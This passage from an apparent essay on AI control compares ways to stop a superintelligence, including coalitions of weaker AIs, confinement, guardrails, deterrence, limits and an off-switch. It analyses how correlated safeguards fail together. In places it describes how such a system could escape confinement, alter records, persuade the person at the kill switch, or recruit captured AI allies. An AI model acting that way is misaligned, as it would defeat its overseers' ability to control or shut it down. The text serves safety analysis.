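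A complete halt would make a coalition against S unnecessary while the halt lasted. A limit would make a coalition more likely to win, because it directly restricts the capability gap. For this purpose, the limit should be set relative to the weaker systems as well as to people. Suppose the rules let S be 400 Elo points above people. People opposing it alone could expect to score 9 percent. If the weaker systems were only 100 points behind S, each could expect to score 36 percent, not counting the advantage of having twenty of them.

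### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Main requirement | Dependence on the capability gap | Advance preparation | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Enough strength, members that stay loyal, and action in time | High, since a wider gap favours S | Very helpful, but members could improvise | S wins, perhaps with captured members helping it |
| Alignment | The intended goals, and a way to confirm them | Low for a system with the right goals, high for checking them | Essential | S looks safe and is not |
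| Confinement | No way out through software, staff or answers | High | Essential | S is loose, and outsiders know little about it |
| Scientist AI | A predictor without goals that can foresee the harm S might do | High | Essential, including years of research | The guardrail approves a dangerous action |
| Single guardian | The right goals and a lead over everyone else | Needs a large gap in its own favour | Essential, and before any rival | Nobody can correct it |
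| Deterrence | Rivals able to see a dangerous project and willing to stop it | Low before S exists, high afterwards | Essential | War, or the project finishes anyway |
| Limits or a halt | A measure that is hard to cheat, and enforcement | Low while it holds, because it keeps the gap small | Essential | Whoever cheats gains a lead over those who complied |

A coalition is the only one of these approaches that people could still try after the others had failed. That is an advantage, but the coalition may have to start when the superintelligence has already escaped and its abilities are unknown.

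### When safeguards fail together

None of these methods is reliable alone, so the natural response is to use several. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But they say that nobody can feasibly confirm that much independence, and that there is little reason to expect it. Some situations are hard enough that every safeguard may get them wrong.

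Suppose S's makers have three safeguards that each fail 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once, such as S being much more capable than anyone realised, and the other failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 20 percent of the time, but all three now fail together 10.1 percent of the time.

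A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, lowering the figure to 10.0 percent. A much less reliable safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 5 percent. S's makers should therefore sometimes prefer a less reliable safeguard to a more reliable one that resembles those they already have.

Many of the methods above share weaknesses. Alignment, Scientist AI and the coalition's reviewers all depend on training to produce what developers intended. Deterrence and agreed limits both depend on measuring capability correctly. A single flaw in the company's software could defeat both confinement and the six systems that watch S from inside the company. If S is far more capable than its makers believe, that alone may let it defeat its confinement, its guardrail and the coalition.

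Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from self-driving cars. Engineers may add a safety system that checks the car's planned movements, but if it uses the same picture of the road as the main system, neither system will detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. The coalition would have the same problem if all twenty systems relied on records that S could alter.

Combining different sources of information can also fail. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A coalition could miss S in the same way if one system reported a strange payment, another a strange order for computers and a third a gap in the records, but nobody was responsible for putting the reports together.

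Nuclear power stations are a better model. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, much simpler system shuts it down if it exceeds them anyway. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for the final guarantee of safety, but the second system is still useful because it makes emergency shutdowns rare.

The weaker AI systems could be the middle layer of protection against a superintelligence. They would catch most problems early, backed up by something that needs no intelligence, such as a switch in the building that cuts power to the superintelligence's computers. The switch would not share the AI systems' training faults. The superintelligence could not disable it by persuasion, but it might persuade the person responsible for pressing the switch not to do so. The switch protects people only while the superintelligence has no copies elsewhere, so the other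 safeguards have to keep the superintelligence in the building.
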